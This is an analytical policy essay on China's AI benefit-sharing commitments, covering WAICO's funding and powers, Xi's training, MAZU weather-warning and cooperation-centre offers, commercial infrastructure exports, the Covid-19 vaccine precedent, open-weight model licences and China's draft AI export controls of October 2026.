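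Suppose WAICO had an annual budget of $20 million and its members together had 200 units. Each unit would cost $100,000 a year, so a country with 50 units would owe $5 million and a country with half a unit would owe $50,000. These figures are illustrative, since the Council has not yet adopted its financial rules.

Contributions of this kind fund the organisation and rise only if its budget grows or a country moves to a higher class. Like ordinary aid, they have no direct link to AI profits. The poorest members also pay. In the example, Lesotho would owe $50,000 even if WAICO trained no engineers there, although the training could easily be worth more than the fee.

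WAICO may accept gifts from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and others, provided the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. Alibaba could therefore donate money, or perhaps computing time, but Article 9 does not require it to.

Magliveras takes the reference to revenue from projects to mean that WAICO may sell services to members, non-members or other organisations. The Postal Union already charges for some of its products. If WAICO charged a health ministry for advice on choosing a diagnostic system, the ministry would be funding the organisation meant to help it. A fee might still be reasonable if it kept the service running, but charging for the service would not count as sharing the benefits of AI.

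### Two kinds of duty

The six questions give very different answers for the members' contributions and for the sharing of AI.

| Question | Contributions to WAICO's budget | Sharing AI or its proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes? | Every state that has ratified | No one |
| Who receives? | WAICO | Developing countries are the intended beneficiaries |
| What? | Money | Access to technology and services, training, joint research |
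| How much? | An amount the Council sets | No amount |
| What triggers the duty? | Membership, once a year | Nothing |
| What follows a breach? | The debt remains, even after withdrawal | Nothing |

The left-hand column describes a real obligation, and China will be among the first countries subject to it. Some of the money members contribute will presumably go towards training and other help for poorer members, which would make China's contribution a form of benefit sharing in practice. But the members decide how to spend the money when they adopt a budget, and they could spend most of it on offices and conferences in Shanghai.

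The right-hand column is nearly the same as the one for resolution 78/311. According to SESEC's English summary, Xinhua listed capacity building as WAICO's first priority, so that developing countries "benefit equally" from AI. Xinhua also assured governments that membership would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. A duty to hand over models or profits would be a considerable constraint, and countries that joined on this understanding could reasonably object to it.

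### Whether WAICO could adopt sharing rules later

Magliveras thinks WAICO could make binding rules on AI, in the form of principles and guidelines, without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from UN talks. He cites no article that gives the Council power to bind members in this way, so that power would depend on how members come to read the agreement. Article 3 does at least allow them to coordinate "governance rules", which could include a rule on sharing AI's benefits.

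An essay on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, proposed a much stronger version of WAICO, a treaty body that would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology. It compared the need for such a body with the need that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The signed agreement covers the coordination of standards and some technical cooperation, but its six functions do not include monitoring. Inspection powers would not ensure that benefits are shared. The IAEA has inspectors, but it pays for most of its technical help to poorer members out of voluntary contributions.

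A more modest rule could borrow from the Green Growth Institute, whose founding agreement has a special class of "contributing member" for countries that give at least $15 million over three years, or $10 million over the first two. Joining that class is voluntary, but it commits a country to a specific amount. WAICO's Council could similarly recognise as a provider any member that offers poorer members a fixed number of chip-hours of computing power a year. China would probably qualify easily, and other governments could count the hours it provided.

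Companies could also share profits through WAICO without waiting for its members to agree on a rule. The windfall clause needs a distributor to receive the money and pass it on, and Article 9 lets WAICO accept contributions from companies. Zhipu or DeepSeek could sign a contract promising WAICO a rising share of any enormous profits. The Council would have to approve the arrangement and decide how to spend the money. The spending decision might be harder, because 38 governments would each have a view on who should get the money.

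A compulsory rule faces more serious obstacles. Most members have little AI to share, so they would mainly be voting on what China should give them. They might well have the votes, since 20 of the 29 members could pass such a rule over China's objection if the agreement allowed the Council to make it. But China is the host, the only member with companies at the frontier of AI, and very likely one of the largest contributors, so the others would hesitate to pass a rule that might drive it out. The companies are also not members of WAICO, so China would have to pass a law before a Council decision could apply to DeepSeek's profits.

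The right to withdraw is a problem for any promise to share AI profits made before anyone knows who will earn them. Suppose that in 2028 the Council adopted a rule requiring members to pay WAICO a tenth of all AI profits above a very high threshold, that China accepted it because the threshold seemed remote, and that a Chinese company passed the threshold in 2035. China could give notice that year and leave in 2036, owing at most what had fallen due before it left. The rule would have insured the other members for only about twelve months against a Chinese company winning the AI race, and it would have insured China against an American company winning only if the United States had joined.

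## What China has delivered abroad

The day after 29 states signed the WAICO agreement, Xi Jinping made three offers that are easier to check than anything in the agreement. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he said that over the next five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. It would also bring its weather-warning system, MAZU, into use in 30 countries and develop AI application centres with six regional groupings: the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN (Southeast Asia), CELAC (Latin America and the Caribbean), BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a political and security body covering much of Eurasia.

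| Question | Training | Centres | MAZU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes? | China | China, with the six groupings | China |
| Who receives? | Developing countries | Members of the groupings | 30 countries, not named |
| What? | Places on courses and seminars | Centres for applying AI | A weather-warning system |
| How much? | 5,000 places | No budget or size | 30 countries |
| What triggers the duty? | A five-year deadline | A five-year deadline | A five-year deadline |
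| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

All three are benefit-sharing commitments, and none depends on what China earns. The offers of training and MAZU include numbers, which China's 2025 and 2026 action plans lack.

Some of the terms are vague. Xi didn't say whether the 30 countries include the seven that already had MAZU when he spoke. The centres could be anything from a small office to a laboratory with its own chips. Their location also matters, because most engineers in the African Union's 55 member states could not easily travel to Shanghai.

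### A thousand places a year

Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, has 134 members, so an equal division would give each about seven places a year, or 37 in total. That could cover most of the officials who deal with technology in Tonga, which has about 100,000 people, but it would make little difference in Ethiopia, which has more than 120 million.

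Xi did not say what the training would cost. If flights, lodging and teaching cost 70,000 yuan (about $10,000) a person, which should be ample for a course of a week or two, the 1,000 places would cost 70 million yuan a year. In the same speech, Xi put the size of China's core "smart economy" industries at more than 1 trillion yuan. The training would equal about 0.007 percent of that. The comparison is rough, because the trillion yuan measures the industries' size and not their profits. Even at ten times the assumed cost, the training would equal less than 0.1 percent.

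The offer is also small compared with China's other training for foreigners. In September 2024 Xi offered African countries alone 60,000 training places across all subjects over three years.

Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, described a workshop at Peking University in September 2026 as the first step towards the 5,000 places. It lasted six days and drew representatives from 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). It was the fourth in a series that the foreign ministry began two years earlier. China organised the first with the UN in Shanghai (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2024), and António Guterres attended the opening. The second, at Tsinghua University in May 2025, included officials from ASEAN and the African Union, according to Sun's *AI capacity building workshop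 kicks off in Beijing* (2025). The roughly 180 participants whom Fu Cong mentioned at the UN attended these first two workshops. The third, in October 2025, was much smaller, with 38 people from 21 countries by Yao's count.

At 38 to 90 people a workshop, China would need about 11 to 26 workshops a year to fill 1,000 places. It held four in two years. It could still reach the target easily if it counts other ministries' courses, which could fill many of the places without much new training. The science ministry, for example, brought 21 people from 12 developing countries to Shanghai for two weeks in April 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). In June it held a 15-day course on AI in industry, according to China Daily's *AI experts from 10 countries attend industrial AI training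 in Shanghai* (2026). China's weather service has trained nearly 1,000 foreign specialists in recent years, about as many as the new offer requires in one year.

It is also unclear whether China kept its older promise to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. The foreign ministry's own series had reached only three by then, so China can have kept the promise only by counting other events. China released a progress report on the 2024 plan at a forum in October 2026. When reporters asked the spokesman Guo Jiakun about the report, he talked about digital sovereignty and a stronger voice for developing countries, according to People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), but he gave no totals.

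A week in Beijing can help a civil servant write a better AI strategy or ask a supplier harder questions, but it can't train an engineer. Opening the September workshop, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said that capacity building should give developing countries the "underlying capabilities" to develop on their own. Officials who attended wanted much the same. China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026) reports that they sought access to talent, infrastructure, AI models and governance expertise. The workshop could directly supply only governance expertise and perhaps a little talent.

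Companies sometimes work on a larger scale than the state. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, signed an agreement with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, four times as many as Xi offered to train across the whole developing world. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a company can train thousands of people through a short online course. Huawei also benefits from having more people who know its products.

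### The cooperation centres

Two of the six groupings had a centre, or plans for one, before Xi spoke. The China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Centre dates from January 2025 and is based in Shanghai, according to Basu. A forum between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization had released a plan for an application centre, covering digital infrastructure, industry and training. Xi's offer may expand these two or simply include them, while the other four would be new.

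The clearest result so far comes from the China-Laos AI Innovation Cooperation Center, which works on computing infrastructure, a Lao-language model and applications for particular industries. In September 2025 it released LaoAI, a national model trained on Lao text. Laos has around eight million people, so commercial developers have little reason to spend much on their language, a gap that public money can fill. Yao describes LaoAI as serving the Lao public and domestic industries but gives no user numbers and no performance comparison with foreign models that also handle Lao.

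Basu expects that China, when it gives such help, will keep control over how the technology operates. He warns that a model from a Chinese company might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it. A Lao ministry could correct some of this if it trained its own staff and held its own copy of the model, but would find it much harder if it relied on the centre for every update.

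### MAZU, the weather-warning system

The MAZU early warning system shows more of what China can deliver than the workshops do. Its name stands for "multi-hazard, alert, zero-gap and universal" and is also the name of a Chinese sea goddess. The China Meteorological Administration launched the system in July 2025 in response to a UN campaign to give everyone early warning of dangerous weather. It donated a city version to Djibouti and Mongolia the same day, in front of the head of the World Meteorological Organization, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025).

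The system takes in data from China's Fengyun satellites and from ground stations, and shows Chinese forecasts alongside those of American, European and Japanese institutions so forecasters can see where they differ. It then estimates how the weather will affect crops, roads, ships or buildings. Countries can use it in two main ways. The cloud version runs on remote servers and delivers finished products to weather services without powerful computers. A customised version becomes part of a country's daily operations and can draw on local observations. *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries* (2026), from Pakistan's state news agency APP, gives examples of the adaptations: Jordan has warnings in Arabic, Mongolia uses the system for sandstorms, and Pakistan has added its own radar data.

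The two versions of MAZU explain most of the difference between the large and small numbers that officials quote. *China’s AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South* (Peng, 2026) reported that in July 2026 seven countries had the system on the ground and 40 had tried the cloud version. By October the figures were eight and more than 50, according to Global Times' *China’s Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026). Peng writes that countries "tested" the cloud version, while APP refers to "users in more than 40 countries". The cloud total could therefore include both weather services that tried MAZU briefly and those that rely on it daily.

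"Deployed" is also a loose term. China delivered a customised version to Sri Lanka in April 2026, according to Zhao (2026), in *Upgraded MAZU to enhance forecasting*, and by July Sri Lanka was on the list of seven. In November China delivered a "box" that runs the platform on local hardware, which should enter service by the end of the year. Djibouti's upgrade, due at about the same time, will forecast on a grid of 3 kilometres instead of 9, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026). The finer grid could help port operators see whether a sandstorm will reach their cranes, though it does not by itself make a forecast more accurate.

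China looks likely to reach 30 countries. It went from none to eight in about 15 months, a rate of six a year. If the 30 include the first seven, China needs 22 more by July 2031, or fewer than five a year. If they don't, it needs about six a year, roughly its present pace.

If relations with China soured, a country that uses only the cloud version could lose it overnight. A country with the box would keep a working system, at least until the hardware failed or the models went out of date, though it would still need the satellite data.

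### Gifts, loans and sales

China exports much more AI infrastructure through the Digital Silk Road, the technological part of the Belt and Road Initiative, than through workshops and weather systems. Most of these exports are commercial, but Chinese accounts of AI as a public good tend to list them alongside the gifts. Yao, for example, includes a Tencent data centre project and a Huawei cloud service in the same chapter as LaoAI and MAZU.

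| Form | Example | Sum | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | MAZU for Djibouti and Mongolia | No published price | China |
| Cheap loan | Data centre and smart-city project at Konza, Kenya | About $173 million | Kenya, over time |
| Company investment | Tencent's cloud region in Saudi Arabia | More than $150 million | Tencent, which then charges customers |
| Sale | Government and bank cloud in Cambodia, built on Huawei software | No published price | The Cambodian operator and its customers |

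The Kenyan loan dates from April 2019, before the current boom in AI, but a country needs data centres of this kind to run models at home. China lent the money on easy terms and Huawei won the contract. In such a deal, the gift is the interest the borrower saves. On every $100 million, a rate of 2 percent instead of 8 saves $6 million in the first year and less each year as the borrower repays. Kenya still owes the whole $173 million, and much of it went to a Chinese company.

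Tencent's investment in Saudi Arabia is in some ways the opposite of aid, because the company puts in its own money, owns what it builds and expects a profit, and its customers are in one of the richest countries in the region. Saudi firms may well gain from faster cloud services nearby. Alibaba has opened a second data centre in Dubai on the same commercial basis, and a TikTok subsidiary is adding servers in Thailand. In Brazil, the Chinese power company State Grid uses its own AI model to help inspect more than 16,000 kilometres of transmission lines. Brazilians benefit if the power stays on, but the lines belong to State Grid's Brazilian subsidiary, so any savings go first to the Chinese parent.

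Low prices are the strongest argument for counting some of these sales as a benefit to poorer countries. Basu, who is critical of Chinese policy, accepts that Chinese equipment is often cheaper and quicker to install than Western alternatives. A government that can afford a Chinese data centre but not an American one is better off for having the choice. Basu also writes that Huawei's place in the networks of many developing countries gives Beijing leverage over those countries, and notes allegations that Chinese equipment contains back doors for spying. Cambodia's "sovereign" cloud keeps data inside the country but runs on Huawei software.

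Unlike most Western donors, China does not report its aid and loans to the OECD project by project, so there is no official total for what it has given, lent or invested for AI abroad. The available figures mostly cover loans and business deals. The gifts are largely in kind, and without prices it is unclear whether the MAZU programme, for example, is worth $5 million or $500 million.

### Counts and results

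Nearly all the figures for delivery come from the Chinese government, Chinese state media or the companies that did the work. The counts are probably accurate, since a foreign ministry has little reason to invent a workshop that dozens of foreign officials attended, but they measure only activity. Yao reports that by April 2026 the weather service had supplied data products to 153 countries and regions and training to 89. Neither figure shows how many people received a warning in time to act on it.

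The most direct evidence from a recipient is an interview with Furrukh Bashir, a research director at the Pakistan Meteorological Department, in *At MAZU's 'birthplace,' exploring how China's intelligent meteorological solution* (Lin, Yu and Chen, 2026). Bashir said that forecasters used to gather data in different formats from separate workstations, and that MAZU put it all on one screen. He also said that during the 2026 monsoon the system improved flash-flood assessments and gave the disaster authorities extra days to organise evacuations. His account is specific, and he is well placed to know, but it includes no figures, and he gave it to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, for a series celebrating Chinese technology.

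Pakistan's weather service could test MAZU fairly simply by comparing the floods it predicted with those that occurred, counting the false alarms, and measuring how much warning it gave. The service would also need the same figures for earlier monsoons or for districts that still use the old methods. Even good results would not show whether villagers heard the warnings and had somewhere to go. According to APP, Pan Jinjun, chief engineer of China's weather service, said that AI models have been trained on too few examples of extreme weather and need to become more reliable before forecasters can fully trust them.

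More figures are available for the commercial projects, but the evidence is no better. Yao reports that a Chinese system of drones and image recognition raised yields on Malaysian palm plantations by more than 10 percent. Without knowing which plantations took part or how others fared in the same season, readers cannot tell how much of the increase was due to the technology. Yao concludes that the effectiveness of some platforms and projects still has to be tested through continued operation.

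Praise from foreign leaders adds little evidence of what China has delivered. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, along with Guterres, commended China's contribution. They were guests at the conference, and the account of their remarks comes from the Chinese government, which hosted it.

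### The Covid-19 vaccine

China made a similar promise earlier about Covid-19 vaccines, and its record on that promise is much easier to examine. On 18 May 2020 Xi told the World Health Assembly that a Chinese vaccine, once in use, would be a "global public good" and would help make vaccines accessible and affordable in developing countries. Officials now use the same Chinese term, *gonggong chanpin*, for AI. No vaccine had yet completed a large trial, so Xi spoke before anyone knew whose would work. His promise is about the closest a Chinese leader has come to an ex ante commitment that he then had to act on, though it set no price or number of doses.

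Large shipments of Chinese Covid-19 vaccines began around the start of 2021, when the United States was keeping almost all its vaccine at home. Indonesia, Turkey, Brazil and Chile began their vaccination campaigns largely with CoronaVac, made by the Beijing company Sinovac. Bridge Consulting, a Beijing firm that tracked the deals, counted roughly 1.9 billion doses sold abroad by late 2022 and a little over 300 million pledged as gifts, so gifts made up about one dose in seven. Most of the doses went to Asia and Latin America.

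Africa received much less. In November 2021 Xi promised the continent another billion vaccine doses, 600 million as donations and the rest through joint production. The following August, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China had supplied Africa with 189 million. Demand had fallen by then, there and elsewhere, so China was not entirely responsible for the shortfall, but vaccines are less valuable when they arrive after the worst of an emergency.

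Buyers often paid high prices for Chinese vaccines. Hungary's contract with the state-owned company Sinopharm priced its vaccine at about €30 a dose, while AstraZeneca was selling its own at cost for a few euros. Sinovac made a net profit of about $14.5 billion in 2021, mostly from a vaccine that China's president had called a global public good, and it had no duty to share any of it with the countries that bought the vaccine. The windfall clause wouldn't have helped those countries, because the profit was about 0.015 percent of gross world product, well below the 0.1 percent at which payments would begin.

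The United States made a weaker promise than China but donated nearly 700 million Covid-19 vaccine doses, over twice as many as China pledged to donate. It sent most of them abroad only after Americans had had the chance to be vaccinated. A nurse in Jakarta in February 2021 benefited more from a Chinese dose that her government had bought than she would have from an American gift a year later.

The vaccine also worked, according to evidence from Chile, which bought it. Jara, Undurraga and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of an Inactivated SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine in Chile*, followed about 10 million people and compared those who had received CoronaVac with those who were unvaccinated. Two doses prevented about 66 percent of Covid-19 cases and 86 percent of deaths from the disease. Chile had good health records and its own researchers, so the evidence did not depend on Sinovac's claims. There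 is no comparable independent evidence for China's AI programmes abroad.

The vaccine case shows that when Chinese leaders call something a public good, they may mean mostly sales, at whatever price the buyer will accept, and that such sales can save many lives. It is a fair guide to what China might do with computing power, which is scarce as vaccine was, but a less reliable guide to what it might do with published models.

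China's COVID-19 vaccine exports are least useful as evidence about the situation that proposals to commit in advance to sharing AI's benefits are meant for, in which one country has a large lead. Several countries had a vaccine by early 2021, so China was competing with other suppliers for influence and gave up no strategic advantage by exporting doses. A country with a large lead in AI would have no such rivals, and it could lose that lead by sharing its best systems.

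## Open-weight models as sharing without a promise

Chinese AI reaches far more people abroad through published models than through workshops or weather forecasting systems. Foreign users can keep using the weights they have downloaded, but no treaty or pledge requires a laboratory to publish a model's weights, so they have no right to future releases.

### From a download to a product

Suppose a software company in Kathmandu wants to build an assistant that helps nurses write patient notes in Nepali. It can download a Qwen or DeepSeek model from Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish models, or from ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent. It can then use free software to run the model on its own server, without opening an account with any Chinese firm or sending patients' records out of Nepal.

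The company can then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples of the task, in this case a few thousand nursing notes. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that the developer put in. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors.

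Whether the company can sell its assistant to hospitals depends on the licence. The MIT licence, a standard licence for free software, lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. The Apache 2.0 licence grants similar rights, adds permission to use relevant patents, and makes the copyright permission irrevocable. Both exclude any warranty, so the company in Kathmandu would find it hard to hold the developer responsible if the assistant got a dose wrong.

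*China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 carry MIT licences. Alibaba has published most of its open Qwen models under Apache 2.0. But *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a developer's blog post from Old Zhang's AI Learning, describes a shift towards stricter terms at other companies.

| Model | Licence | Commercial use |
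|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2 | MIT | Free |
| Most open Qwen models | Apache 2.0 | Free |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Free, but very large products must display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Free inside a company; larger firms that sell it as a service need an agreement |
| MiniMax M2.7 | "MIT-style", with added restrictions | Only with written permission |

Moonshot tightened its licence terms between K2 and K3. Willison (2026) recounts in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K2 licence of July 2025 required only attribution, and only from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells the model as a service needs a deal with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million a year, a twelfth of the earlier revenue threshold. Zheng lists K3 as another MIT release, but that article appeared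 six days before Moonshot published the weights.

The right to resell matters most to people who will never download a model. Under an MIT licence, any data centre can host the model and sell access to it, so hosts in Singapore and São Paulo compete with the developer and push the price towards the cost of running the chips. The newsletter Interconnected expects Moonshot's deals with K3 hosts to give it a share of their revenue. The hosts will probably pass some of that cost on to their customers.

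### What the user still needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Downloading them over a 100-megabit connection takes about 35 hours. Running the model is harder, because the weights must fit in the chips' memory. The weights alone require 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the text the model is working on requires more. If 24 such chips rent for $2.50 an hour each, keeping K3 available around the clock costs about $525,000 a year. According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), buying the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars.

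The company in Kathmandu would more likely choose a small model. One with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. But small models store less information and make more mistakes, especially in languages with little text online. A hospital in Nepal may have the same licence as a bank in Frankfurt but get less use out of it. The hospital also needs steady electricity and an engineer who can keep the system running and notice when its answers are wrong.

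Developers rarely publish the training data along with the weights, so outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch or check what it learned from. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Zheng that Chinese models are quite open in their weights but slightly less so in their source. DeepSeek shares more knowledge than most developers. It has published detailed technical papers, and its R1 licence expressly allows people to use the model's outputs to train other models, which American companies' terms usually forbid for competing products.

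Users have no claim on the developer's profits either. If DeepSeek became the richest company in the world, the clinic that had helped make its models popular would still have only its copy of the weights.

### Downloads and users

Alibaba had released more than 400 Qwen models by February 2026, and Yao reports a billion downloads and 200,000 derivatives. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because a company's servers may fetch the same file each time they restart. Many derivatives are just compressed copies of the original.

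Independent counts are consistent with this. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers at about 16 percent. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, measures how much text the models process. By that measure, Chinese open models rose from about 1 percent of weekly use in late 2024 to almost 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who pay for access, so its figures are weak evidence of use in clinics or schools.

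There is less evidence from poorer countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Much of that use was probably through DeepSeek's free chatbot, which the company runs on its own servers and could switch off.

Sunflower, a model for 31 Ugandan languages, is a clearer example of what open weights make possible. The Kampala nonprofit Sunbird AI built it in 2025 from Alibaba's Qwen 3. Commercial developers had little reason to serve most of those languages. Sunbird did not need Alibaba's permission or money, and Uganda can keep the model whatever Alibaba does next.

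Malaysia has used Chinese models on a larger scale. According to Yao, the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure that uses Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. The country's national platform for offering models as a service and a training laboratory called Z·UM AI Lab have adapted Z.ai's models for local use. Yao describes this as Southeast Asia's first "sovereign full-stack" AI ecosystem, one that a country controls at every layer from chips to applications.

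That claim goes too far. Malaysia has sovereignty over the models it already holds, since it can keep its data at home and continue to run them if relations with China deteriorate. But that sovereignty doesn't extend to future models or to the chips, which wear out and come from China. Malaysia's trade ministry also said in May 2025 that Skyvast's project was a private venture the government had not endorsed. The project is better evidence that Malaysian companies want Chinese technology than that the Malaysian state controls that technology.

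### Why the laboratories say they publish

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave his reasons for releasing models openly in a July 2024 interview with Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers take pride in having others follow their work. He thought keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage when the technology is changing so fast. When the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek would turn to closed models, as OpenAI and Mistral had, Liang said it would not.

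This is probably the nearest any of the founders has come to a promise, and DeepSeek has kept to it so far, most recently with its V4 models. But Liang's remark to a journalist was not a binding commitment, and he made it when High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek. The company reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Investors who have put in that much may be less willing to let DeepSeek give its models away.

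Alibaba has been more openly commercial. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that Qwen would stay on an open path and become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from the services around it. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has likewise said that wider use of AI models increases demand for cloud computing, which Alibaba sells. At the conference where Wu spoke, the company launched Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, without publishing the weights.

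A Moonshot engineer wrote on his personal blog in July 2025 that the company had published K2 partly to make a name for itself. He also mentioned outside help, since volunteers had produced compressed versions and versions for Apple computers within a day. He thought publishing also raised the company's own standards, because outsiders can test open weights themselves and a laboratory cannot hide a weak model behind a polished app.

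None of these statements sets out which models the company will publish, how soon or for how many years. It is clear who receives what, since anyone can download the files. But no event obliges a company to publish, and a user whose business depends on the next Qwen model has no remedy if Alibaba sells that model only through its cloud. The Chinese government hasn't created an obligation either. The 2025 action plan encouraged open source, and Xi did so again in July 2026. Webster points out that Xi's phrase, "open source and openness", comes from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed, and that Xi also called for security and control in the same speech.

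### The models that stay closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 and compared its performance with that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It did not release the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The decision continued its existing practice of giving away its smaller and mid-sized models and charging for the best. Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025, and it sells Qwen 3.6-Plus only through a paid interface. The billion downloads therefore do not include Alibaba's strongest models.

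Moonshot published its best model that month. It began to offer Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, and in early December the model led all open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). K3 followed a similar pattern in July. Only Moonshot can offer the model for about ten days after a launch, and then other hosts can too.

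Cost and shareholder pressure could bring Moonshot and others closer to Alibaba's practice. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, points to cost. Larger models are more expensive to train, and a laboratory can charge more for a model it keeps closed. Moonshot is preparing to go public, and Zhipu and MiniMax already have shareholders. The new licences for K3 and MiniMax M2.7 suggest that companies can seek revenue without fully closing a model, by leaving the weights online and limiting what others may sell.

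The other pressure is safety. A developer can fix a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't fix copies on other people's machines. Moonshot tried to deal with this by removing material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model Moonshot released to the public was still much more capable at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

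Webster thinks Beijing could plausibly step in if such cyber risks threatened China's own interests. He is less persuaded by the common prediction that the Communist Party will close the models because dissidents might use them. The state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach other people, and few dissidents could afford the hardware.

### How people abroad could lose access

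Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Hugging Face could delete a page, but thousands of copies would remain on other computers. Access to hosted models is much easier to cut off. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. A hospital relying on either model would have lost access overnight, while one running DeepSeek on its own server would have been unaffected.

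A government can still stop the next release. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026), the Reuters report that is also the source for the account of the American order, was the first public sign that China might do so. Three people familiar with the talks told Potkin that officials had met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, over the previous month. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings. Two of the three said participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, including open ones, though the limits might apply only to future models.

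Potkin also found a proposal that suggests how the limits might work. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file some information, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. For the most sensitive frontier models, they suggested banning publication or restricting use to China.

Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) says the consultations were still going on two weeks later, when the Financial Times reported on them. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says people in the industry had reportedly warned regulators against tighter controls. Laboratory leaders told Asia Society researchers at the Shanghai conference that month that they felt no government pressure to close their models. In *Reporting Back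 from WAIC 2026*, the researchers suspect that the consensus for open weights may be less durable than those leaders believe.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

The result came on 16 October, when China's commerce and science ministries issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. They proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export, and invited comments until 15 November. Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export anything on the list.

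The draft is much more favourable to open release than the July reports had suggested. The commerce ministry explained the details to Xinhua. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, added further details, which Stan summarises.

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Using weights or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishing a restricted model as open source | Licence needed, with near-automatic approval |
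| Selling access through an interface, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad | Licence needed |
| Running a restricted model in the company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, with near-automatic approval |
| Exporting a large model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |

For large models, Yuyuan Tantian gave three thresholds: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the second threshold, but the draft exempts it because its weights are already public.

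The capability threshold is the most important for the future because it covers the ten best models in the world, whatever their size. A limit on parameters can become outdated as developers find ways to build better models with fewer of them. If a Chinese company ever takes a commanding lead, its best model will fall under the controls. The draft would then let the company publish the model almost automatically, unless it belonged to a banned category, such as models trained on core data. But the ministry could withdraw this easy approval in the next revision of the catalogue, which it has revised several times since 2001.

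Registration has not stopped releases so far. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish their models and license them overseas, though neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also became public that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro followed in November. The registration form is poorly suited to open release because it requests the technology's recipients and their countries, which a laboratory can't know when it posts a file online. The ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December.

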